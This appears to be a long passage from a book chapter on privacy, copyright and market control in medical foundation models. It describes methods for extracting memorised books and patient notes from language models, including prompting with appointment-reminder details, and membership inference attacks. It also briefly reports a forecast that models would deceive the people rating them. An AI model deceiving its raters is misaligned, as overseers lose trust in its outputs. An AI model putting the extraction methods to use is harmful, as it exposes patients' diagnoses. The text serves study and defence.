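Averages can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Every ten characters through each book, they calculated the probability that the model would generate the next 50 tokens exactly, and they counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

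Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection these books came from. But it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. When the researchers gave it the opening words of the Harry Potter book's first chapter, it wrote out the book almost word for word.

They also ran the control that Cooper later found missing elsewhere. When they tested the method on a book published after the model's training, they found only the copyright notice and some popular quotations. With a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, they found only widely quoted passages, such as Bible verses.

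Model size mattered less for obscure books. By the strictest measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised slightly less of the novel *Sandman Slim* than a model with 12 billion weights. Books probably differ because of repetition, since people quote Harry Potter all over the internet.

Safeguards on hosted models don't fully prevent extraction either. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered text from four such models, ranging from a small part of a book to nearly all of it.

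### Health records

Results on famous novels may exaggerate the danger to patients, because patient records aren't quoted all over the internet the way those novels are. Two studies tested models trained on health records.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) examined a model trained on a public set of hospital records without names. The records consist of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, and the model continues a patient's sequence of codes. Given only a patient's age, it predicted sensitive diagnoses little better than chance. For infectious diseases, its AUC was 0.55 with age alone and 0.74 with the first 50 codes of the record.

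That increase may reflect general medical knowledge rather than memorisation. A good model should predict a higher risk of tuberculosis for a patient with a cough and weight loss, whether or not that patient was in its training data. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a low count of certain immune cells, which is a reasonable medical inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulated futures for a 48-year-old, given little information except a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues propose changing a detail, such as the patient's age, and checking whether the prediction remains. If a small change removes it, the model may be reproducing one person's data.

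Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found far more leakage. They continued pretraining an open-weight language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 doctors' notes about 26,948 patients, with names left in. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information.

The model revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance when the prompt contained facts an acquaintance might know, such as the patient's name, age and occupation. But when the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and clinic, which might all appear in an appointment reminder, the model reproduced some training text in 95.9% of its outputs. With these details, its AUC was 0.91 for revealing a past abortion and 0.82 for revealing HIV.

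To test whether the model had memorized diagnoses or was guessing them, Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. For each diagnosis, they chose 100 patients with it and 100 without it from the training data, and the same numbers from outside, and matched them for age, sex and number of notes. If the model had only been guessing from age and sex, it would have done equally well on patients inside and outside the training data.

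The 95.9% figure overstates the harm because it counts matches of 30 tokens, many of which are boilerplate. Of the tokens that matched a patient's notes, 36% came from standard wording such as "Negative for chest pain". The experiment was also close to a worst case, because the researchers left the names in and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis.

Still, the worst case is plausible for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes. Relatives, colleagues and clinic staff are the most likely to know which doctor a patient saw and when, and they may also be the people the patient most wants to hide an abortion from.

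### What smaller models reveal

The hospital's classifier outputs only a score, so it can't reproduce a patient's notes. But a score can reveal whether a person's data were in the training set. Researchers call attempts to find this out membership inference.

Reza Shokri and colleagues published the best-known version in 2017, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The researchers trained imitations of the target model on data they had chosen, so they knew which records were in each imitation's training data. They then trained a classifier to identify those records from the imitations' outputs, and applied it to the target's outputs. For a model trained on Texas hospital stays, the classifier was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

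The fact that a person's data was in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a developer trained a model only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns their diagnosis.

An attack with 70% accuracy is less alarming when few of the people it tests are in the training set. Suppose 100 of 10,000 local people are in the set, and the attack correctly classifies 70% of those who are in it and 70% of those who aren't. It flags 70 people who are in the set and 2,970 who aren't, so only about 2% of the people it flags are in the set.

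Membership inference generally works less well on foundation models. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside their model's training set. Xiong and colleagues explain that it is hard to prove a large language model was trained on a particular text. Researchers would need an otherwise identical model trained without the text to measure how often the method gives false alarms, and training one for each text is too expensive. Xiong and colleagues also report a recommendation to use the method to estimate a model's overall leakage, not as evidence about one person's data.

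Membership inference is a risk for both kinds of model, and it may be worse for small models trained on narrow groups. Extraction of whole passages is mainly a risk for models that generate text. This risk grows with model size, but the model must also be able to output the text. Ronaghi and colleagues cite an attempt to recover patients' conditions from a version of BERT trained on hospital notes, which yielded almost nothing useful. BERT is a foundation model, but it is small and only fills in missing words.

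### Why deletion is hard

If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can delete her scan from its database in seconds. But a developer who has trained a model on the scan has to retrain the model without it to be certain of removing its influence.

Retraining the classifier might take a few hours of computing. For a general model, suppose that training costs $100 million and one patient a week asks for erasure. Retraining after every request would cost $5.2 billion a year. Handling the requests in quarterly batches would cut this to $400 million, but some patients would then wait nearly three months plus the training time.

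Developers therefore look for ways to adjust the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. Xiong and colleagues report that this approach, called approximate unlearning, can need over 100,000 times less computation than retraining. However, it doesn't guarantee that the data are gone.

One difficulty with erasing data from a model is that memories overlap. Xiong and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing selected neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the model's total, cut its recall of memorised text by 60%. That left a good deal of recall intact, and the neurons involved in one memory often contribute to others, so erasing one patient's data may damage other information stored in the model.

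A model can also retain a text that it no longer produces. Chatbot developers train their models in ways that make recitation less likely, but further fine-tuning can bring memorised text back (Cooper; Xiong and colleagues). So a regulator who prompts a model and gets no patient data can't conclude that the weights contain none. Filters that block exact copies as the model writes also let slightly altered copies through.

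Prevention is more reliable. Developers can remove names and duplicates before training. They can also use differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment. This mathematically limits what anyone can learn about an example, but it slows training and usually makes the model less accurate. The limit applies to one record at a time unless the developer designs it otherwise, so a patient with 40 similar notes gets much weaker protection than a patient with one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a proposal, memorisation sinks, that assigns each training text its own set of neurons to memorise it, so that developers can remove those neurons later.

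None of these methods reaches copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

### Whether weights contain personal data

Courts and regulators have to decide whether such weights contain personal data. If they do, a patient may be able to demand erasure from the model, and a hospital that downloads it takes on legal duties towards people who were never its patients. If they don't, those duties apply only to the training and to the model's inputs and outputs.

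Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that simply storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. It reasoned that a model stores only numerical relations between fragments of words, and that these don't refer to an identifiable person as a record does. On this view, people can assert their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model inside it. The authority thought that successful attacks didn't change this, partly because extracting data may take disproportionate effort. It also argued that unlawful training wouldn't by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

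The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it and the likelihood that ordinary queries would produce such data, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board added that unlawful training can affect whether later use of the model is lawful, unless the model is anonymous.

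The Board's approach fits the evidence better. Hamburg's argument about fragments would also apply to a compressed file, which contains no readable names, yet a clinic couldn't escape the law by compressing its records. The law should consider whether someone can get the names out. This was clearly possible with the model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained, but may well be impossible with a model trained on coded records without names.

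But the Board gave no figure for "insignificant", and the formula for repeated attempts shows why a figure matters. A record that comes out once in 1,000 attempts is unlikely to appear in a single attempt, but a program that can send 1,000 prompts in an afternoon is much more likely to extract it.

Whether a model's weights are personal data may also depend on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The case did not involve AI, but by similar reasoning the same weights might be personal data for a clinic that knows its patients' appointments and not for a stranger.

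### Whether weights contain copies

Copyright raises a parallel question, and two European courts gave apparently opposite answers in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that this model wasn't one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

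A week after that judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, and that both the memorised versions in the weights and the lyrics in the output were copies under copyright law. It also held that the legal exception for text and data mining did not cover memorisation. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

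The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the Munich case, the model reproduced song lyrics nearly word for word, while the London court found that the model before it stored none of the images. Under both approaches, much depends on what a particular model has memorised. The remaining disagreement is over whether text can count as stored if it exists only as probabilities spread across billions of weights. Cooper and colleagues think it can, since text that comes out of a model on request must have been in it somewhere.

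American courts had barely addressed the question by then. Ahmed and colleagues report that the first two decisions on language models held that training can be fair use, an exception to copyright, within limits. The authors who sued did not bring compelling evidence in either case that the models could reproduce their books. One of them, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, and Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of that novel from any model they tested. J. K. Rowling would have had a much stronger case on this point. Such differences make it hard for authors to sue as a group.

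Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so if a model's weights are a copy of one memorised novel, a court could in principle order the company to destroy the whole model. Cooper and colleagues add that developers who publish their weights may find it harder to claim fair use than those who keep them in-house, because publishing the weights distributes the copy.

Copyright does little to protect patients, who usually don't own the copyright in their scans or the notes about them. If a hospital won a copyright case against a company over its radiologists' reports, it could then license the reports to that company. Patients' protection comes from confidentiality and privacy rights, and it is still uncertain how far those extend to a trained model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes would be wise to protect the weights as carefully as the notes, at least until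 someone has tested how much an attacker who has a patient's appointment reminder can extract from the model.

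## Commercial control of sensitive data

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes still decides who may use those notes. Critics of foundation models worry that technology companies will increasingly make such decisions instead.

1. Foundation models improve with more data, so they reward whoever holds the most.
2. Only a few firms can afford to train them.
3. Everyone else has to use those firms' models, and has to send them data to do so.
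4. So control of sensitive records passes to companies that the people in the records never chose.

A company can gain control of sensitive data through the records it trains on or through the prompts that users send, and a hospital may guard against one of these routes and overlook the other.

### A kidney app at the Royal Free

The best-known British case of a technology company obtaining patients' records began in 2015, when the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), agreed to give DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. Google had bought DeepMind, an AI company, the year before. DeepMind used the records to build and test Streams, an app that alerts doctors when a blood test suggests a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to the test results and didn't use a foundation model or any other machine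 learning.

The Royal Free relied on implied consent, the principle that people who go to a doctor accept that those treating them will see their records, so it didn't ask the patients for permission. But the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, said that testing an app is not treatment. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly because patients wouldn't have expected this use of their records. The regulator required changes but didn't impose any fines.

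The app gave doctors faster warnings and gave DeepMind a working product. Google later took over DeepMind's health work and retired the app. A patient sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024. Because he was suing for everyone, he could rely only on facts true of every patient, and those facts were not enough to support a claim.

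The demonstrated harm is that 1.6 million people had no say in who received their records. Nobody has shown that DeepMind leaked or sold the records. To get them, DeepMind needed only an agreement with the organisation that held the data, and none of the conditions in the critics' argument.

### Foresight and the NHS

Foresight is a foundation model that researchers at University College London and King's College London built to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained the national version, announced in May 2025, on the records of about 57 million people in England, with names removed.

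Private companies contributed a great deal to the project without getting control of the records, which stayed with the NHS. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing, and the model's design came from Meta's Llama 2. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, a computer system in which approved people can analyse records but can't take them away.

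Nobody asked the patients individually here either. Family doctors had supplied the records for COVID-19 research, the only purpose for which the project had approval. In 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had told it the records would be used to train an AI model, and questioned whether the approval covered this. NHS England paused the project. The model was still a research tool, so neither patients nor companies had gained much from it.

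The dispute was about the purpose of the training, and it would have been much the same if no company had been involved. NHS England could stop the project because it still held both the records and the model.

### Epic's pooled records

Epic, which supplied the sepsis model that missed most patients with the condition, fits the argument better. It runs Cosmos, a database of records pooled from hospitals that use its software. By 2025 Cosmos covered about 300 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), by Waxler and colleagues, many of them Epic employees, describes models trained on the records of 118 million of these patients. Like Foresight, the models predict the next event in a patient's history. They improved with more data and computing power, and on most of 78 tasks they matched or outperformed models built specifically for the task.

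Hospitals choose whether to contribute, and contributors can use the pooled data for their own research. Patients don't get this choice, because American law lets hospitals share records without consent once they have removed names and other identifying details.

A hospital gets a good deal when it contributes a million records and can study hundreds of millions in return. But Epic gains more, because it can build the models into software its customers already use, and it said in 2025 that it planned to bring such predictions to those customers. A rival with equally good engineers would still lack the records.

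Epic holds this position because of its record systems, which are much older than its foundation models. Pretraining has strengthened that position by making the pooled records more valuable.

More data does help, but these cases also show a gap in the critics' argument. Health services and record suppliers own the largest collections of health records, while other companies own the largest general models. An AI company gets control of the records only if their holder hands them over.

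### Brain recordings

Developers can't scrape brain recordings from the internet, so they depend on whoever has collected them. Hanley and colleagues compare a traditional epilepsy detector, trained on roughly 80 hours of EEG, with BrainWave, a foundation model trained on more than 40,000 hours. In the studies they review, models were still improving as they were trained on more data. More varied data also helps. Consumer headbands are noisier than hospital equipment, but they record people typing, watching films and talking to friends, which hospitals can't easily do.

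Emotiv, a consumer wellness and neuromarketing company (neuromarketing uses brain responses to study how people react to products), trained a foundation model on its proprietary recordings and a public archive from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. The archive contains seizure recordings from over 14,000 patients, collected in the early 2000s. Neurosity, another start-up, also built a model on the Temple data, probably with recordings from its own device, and released the model openly.

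Emotiv controls its users' recordings and the model, but not the hospital archive, which was public long before Emotiv used it and which others can still use. Emotiv can profit from a model that patients helped to make when they had their seizures investigated. The patients could hardly have foreseen this, even if they gave general permission for research.

Before foundation models, the need for labels limited how companies could reuse recordings, because a company with seizure labels could build a seizure detector and little else. Pretraining removes that limit, so the same recordings can contribute to a sleep aid or a product that monitors office workers' attention. This is probably the best reason to think foundation models weaken people's control over their data, and it applies to companies of any size.

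It also creates buyers for recordings that used to be worth little to outsiders. Brain.space, a start-up, standardises recordings and licenses them to other developers, a business it calls "brain data as a service". Many consumer neurotechnology companies reserve broad rights to share users' data in aggregate without names, and some can keep the data after a user deletes their account. Hanley and colleagues expect a larger market to develop, like the existing trade in consumer data.

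In *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn that devices which both read and stimulate the brain could steer people's choices without their noticing. But they note that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts, and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress. The strength of the evidence varies widely from one concern to another.

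| Concern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Companies train general models on recordings made for patients' care | Has happened, with the Temple archive |
| Companies keep recordings after users close their accounts | Some companies' terms allow it |
| Someone works out that a person's recording was in the training data | Shown for narrower models of brain scans and EEG, but not for brain foundation models |
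| A brain foundation model reproduces a person's recording | Plausible, but not shown |
| An employer monitors staff with a model trained on patients' recordings | Hypothetical |
| A device steers its user's choices for a third party's benefit | Hypothetical |

Hanley and colleagues think stewardship would protect people better than ownership. A steward looks after data for other people and answers to them for its use. One reason is that the law gives people who contribute data little to own. Copyright doesn't cover brain recordings, because they aren't creative works. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a patient had no property right in cells that doctors had removed from his body and turned into a commercial product. Hanley and colleagues add that the law doesn't settle what contributors are owed morally.

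Payment may also make matters worse. It treats a person's body and medical history as a source of income, and puts the most pressure on poor people to sell. It does nothing about uses that people would refuse at any price. For example, a share of the profits would not have resolved the complaint of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe that gave blood samples for diabetes research and later discovered that researchers had used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins.

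The case for stewardship is persuasive, but it protects patients only if somebody can hold the steward to its duties. A steward can still give data away, and the Royal Free was already supposed to be looking after its patients' records when it shared them.

### Prompts as a second channel

A hospital can refuse to share its archive with a company and still send it patient data every day in prompts. *Black Box Absorption* (Cao, 2025) traces how a prompt could be used to train a model. The terms of service let the company use what people type to improve its services. The company's software scans the prompt for forbidden content and logs the prompt. The company may then have staff or contractors review some logged conversations, collect the useful ones into a dataset, and train the next model on them.

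Cao reconstructed this route from companies' published documents and gives no figures for how many prompts follow it. The paper is mainly about inventors who lose control of their ideas, but its most useful point for hospitals is that removing names doesn't protect everything of value. If a clinic describes a new way of sorting urgent cases, a model could learn the method from a prompt that mentions no patient.

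Whether a company may train on a prompt depends largely on the type of account. OpenAI's terms let it train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on data from business accounts or its API. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years, and everyone else's for 30 days. The change didn't affect its business products. If a radiologist pastes a patient's history into a personal account, the AI company may be allowed to train on it, but it could not train on the same text sent under the hospital's contract.

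A company that doesn't train on prompts may still keep them. OpenAI has normally stored API data for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless a customer has arranged for it to store nothing. Courts can also override a supplier's promise to delete. In May 2025 a US federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The obligation to keep saving new chats lasted until September. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement, so whether it applied to a hospital's chats depended on the hospital's contract.

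Staff often choose to use commercial AI tools before their managers do. In *The humanitarian AI paradox*, van der Boor and van der Boor (2026) cite a survey in which 70% of aid workers used AI every week and 69% relied on commercial platforms such as ChatGPT, while fewer than a quarter of organisations had a formal AI strategy. They are particularly concerned about mental health care in disasters and wars, where people may disclose trauma or suicidal thoughts to a worker whose help they can't realistically refuse. The survey didn't measure how many workers entered such details into these platforms, but it shows that organisations can lose control of data without deciding to give it up.

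### What companies disclose

Outsiders can check very little of what AI companies do with data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each if it has published enough information. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model, and 36 concern its use.

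Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the scores, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

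The results on data were worse. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages and subjects it covers, and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 31% on how they acquired the data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. A hospital that licensed records to one of the other companies might therefore never appear in anything the company published.

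Wan and colleagues also found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others don't explain whether or how these companies remove a user's data from their training data when the user asks them to delete it.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. The 2025 comparison is less reliable because the researchers replaced or revised most of the indicators, made some stricter, and left only nine unchanged. They also added companies that had not submitted reports. Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

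The index also measures disclosure rather than good conduct. A company would earn points for disclosing that it trained on every customer's conversations. But without disclosure, a hospital can't tell which companies do this. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

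### Disclosure laws

Recent laws require developers to disclose some of this information. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties possible from August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers state whether they trained on users' interactions with their services. But they need only give a general description of private datasets that aren't publicly known, so a patient probably couldn't learn from the summary that a particular hospital had supplied records.

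Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain personal information. The state's better-known Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals mainly with catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and is much less useful to people trying to find out where their medical records went.

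Several American states, including Colorado and California, have added brain data to their consumer privacy laws. Hanley and colleagues note that these laws mostly cover recordings from commercial devices and leave out hospital archives and open research data. Health privacy and research ethics rules apply where hospitals and researchers collect the data, but stop applying once an archive releases it without names. The Temple patients' recordings can therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

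None of these laws gives patients control. Disclosure helps a patient only if she can object, or if a regulator or journalist acts on what the company publishes.

### Whether a few firms will dominate

The critics' economic argument is based on the cost of training. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training is expensive, but each further use costs very little. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent to produce. A firm that sells 10 million answers spends an average of $10.01 on each, while one that sells 10 billion spends an average of two cents.

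Shortages of data, computing power and skilled staff make it even harder for new firms to enter the market. Vipra and Korinek also warn that a dominant developer could extend its power into the industries that use its models. For example, a company that supplied a hospital's general model might start selling its own radiology software and make the model less useful to companies selling competing software. Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new firms and possibly regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with privacy as one of the required standards.

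They expected intense competition among models a little behind the most advanced ones. Such models may be good enough for a hospital, and many more organisations can train them. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total. Emotiv and the university researchers behind Foresight also trained specialised models. The claim that only a few firms can train foundation models therefore holds only for the most capable general models.

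Market concentration is also a poor measure of who controls data. Fifty start-ups that sold recordings to each other would have more control over patients' records than a monopolist that deleted every prompt. The market in brain data looks more like the start-ups' market, and competition won't reduce that control if the companies are competing to collect and sell more recordings.

Users can avoid sending their data to a supplier by downloading a model instead. van der Boor and van der Boor point out that an organisation can run an open-weight model offline and adapt it to local guidelines. A hospital can afford the hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so one server with a few specialised processors can hold it.

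An organisation that runs the model locally takes over the testing, filtering and other safety work that the supplier of a hosted model would otherwise do, and aid organisations in particular often lack the staff for it. Van der Boor and van der Boor knew of no evaluations of adapted open-weight models in humanitarian mental health care. Their evidence that such models match proprietary ones comes from comparisons with GPT-4o, which is now old. A hospital that wants the best available model may still have to send its data to a supplier.

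Running a model locally also protects only the prompts. The hospital doesn't regain control of any records the developer trained on, and it may be unable to find out what those records were. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish their models' weights, but all three scored below the average in the transparency index.

### Remedies

Secure research environments address the problem that arose at the Royal Free, where identifiable records went to a company. The data stay with the health service, which can see who uses them and end the access. The EU plans to use such environments for most research under its European Health Data Space, largely from 2029. But Foresight was trained in one and still ran into problems over how the data were used, because controlling where data are held does not determine what people may use them for.

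Foundation models also make these environments harder to run. Staff normally check results before anyone takes them out, and can see whether a table of averages identifies a patient. They can't check a model's billions of weights in the same way, and the weights may contain memorised records. The safest rule is to keep the model inside as well, which limits its use in ordinary hospitals. Hanley and colleagues point out that approval procedures can also favour large companies and universities with staff to handle the paperwork. That would strengthen the organisations the critics worry about.

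A data trust is an independent body that makes decisions about data and has a duty to act for the people the data concern. If 200 hospitals negotiate separately, a developer that dislikes one hospital's terms can go to the next. A trust that represents all 200 can refuse access, or allow the data to be used for diagnosis but not advertising. But it needs enough members to have bargaining power, and it can't recover data that are already public. For older archives, Hanley and colleagues propose that developers review the original consent terms and avoid data whose contributors never considered that it might be used to train models, unless they get further authorisation or have a robust justification. When a dataset combines archives, the strictest terms should apply to all of it for now.

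Benefit sharing gives something back to the people and institutions that supplied the data. Hanley and colleagues suggest subsidised prices in poorer settings, special access tiers for academics, or shared infrastructure, all on terms that outsiders can audit. Epic already gives contributing hospitals access to the pooled records. This is fairer than giving them nothing, but the company keeps control of the data, and patients benefit only if someone passes the hospitals' return on to them.

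Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that a company whose device interpret brain signals should owe its user fiduciary duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. The law already imposes fiduciary duties on doctors and lawyers because they hold power over people who can't easily check their work. The company would have to act for the user's benefit even when selling the data would be more profitable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to build these duties into the technology, partly through what they call a guardian model, and back them with legislation and oversight bodies.

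A duty of loyalty would restrict companies more than a privacy policy does, since users couldn't waive it by clicking "accept" without reading, at least if the law is well written. But it is hard to decide whom a company owes this duty to. Emotiv could owe it to the people who wear its headsets, but the Temple patients aren't its customers, and their interests may conflict with those of customers who want a better model. A guardian model would also need checking, and users could check it no better than they can check the model it guards.

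The hospital can get much of this protection for prompts by contract. The contract can require the supplier not to train on the hospital's data, to delete prompts quickly, and not to share them without permission. The hospital also has to give staff an approved tool that is good enough to use, because the contract doesn't cover a patient's history that a doctor pastes into a personal account.

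## The technical description of the risks and its critics

Bommasani and colleagues based their warning about foundation models largely on emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a model turns out to have abilities nobody explicitly built, and homogenisation means that many organisations rely on the same model. A contract can limit what a supplier does with the hospital's prompts, but it has no effect on either. Critics object that this warning describes models, while people get hurt in hospitals, courts and job markets.

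### How the two properties combine

Bommasani and colleagues describe both properties as having grown over decades. In the 1990s, machine learning algorithms used examples to work out procedures that programmers used to write by hand. From about 2010, deep networks also worked out which features of an image or a text to use. With foundation models, whole abilities emerged from training, such as GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a prompt. Over the same period, developers of different applications came to share the learning algorithm, then the network design, and finally the model. By 2021, almost every leading language system was adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models.

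The hospital's classifier has both properties to some degree. Nobody wrote its rule for spotting a collapsed lung, and other hospitals may have bought it too.

Bommasani and colleagues worry most about models that are both widely shared and poorly understood. Engineers who understand a shared part well can find its flaws and fix them for everyone at once, and if only one clinic uses a model with unknown flaws, the harm stays in that clinic. Neither protection applies when thousands of products are built on a model whose flaws nobody can list.

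In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a response to the Stanford report, Steinhardt agrees with this but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He uses "emergence" in a narrower sense, to mean a change in kind that comes from a change in amount, as when ice warms by one more degree and melts. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for example, appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size. He estimates that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from barely present to everywhere, while institutions often take years or decades to respond. Homogenisation slows their response further, because a model that many other systems are built on is hard to replace. He expected models to become capable of hacking and of deceiving the people whose ratings train them.

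His forecast about hacking has held up well. But his argument for urgency depends partly on abilities arriving suddenly, which other researchers dispute.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergence in a testable way. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of performance against training computation, the line stays close to chance and then climbs.

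"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did clearly better.

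Experts misjudged one of these cases. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, later passed the test without that change.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, however. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A threshold based on computation encourages regulators to watch only the largest models for new abilities, and anyone who does so will miss some.

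*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a radiology report contains ten findings, and the model gets each right independently with probability q. If a report counts as correct only when all ten are right, the model's score is q¹⁰.

| Single findings right | Whole reports right |
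|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left-hand column rises in equal steps. Someone who counts only perfect reports would see almost no progress up to 70% and then a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in addition problems. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, larger models got steadily better at predicting the digits, according to Quanta Magazine.

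Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks where accuracy stayed flat in small models, they found that the probability the models gave to the right answer was already rising. But they thought scoring could only partly explain emergence, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where a model picks one option and there are no intermediate steps to give partial credit for.

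Du and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth measure can improve while a model learns nothing useful. One such measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a set of questions has four options each, and each option is right equally often. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% scores 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model uses any information from the questions. When Du and colleagues ordered models by how well they predicted their training text, some abilities still appeared only past a threshold, even on continuous measures.

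Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together in small models, which suggests that real jumps occur but aren't limited to very large models. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

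Much of this dispute is about which measure should count as "ability". A hospital usually cares whether the whole report is right, and an attacker needs every step of a break-in to work, so the pass rate that jumps is often the one that matters in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is still good news, because a smooth underlying measure makes the jump easier to forecast. A developer who saw accuracy on single findings rise from 70% to 80% over two versions could expect about a third of whole reports to be right after another gain of the same size.

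### Smooth growth that nobody measures

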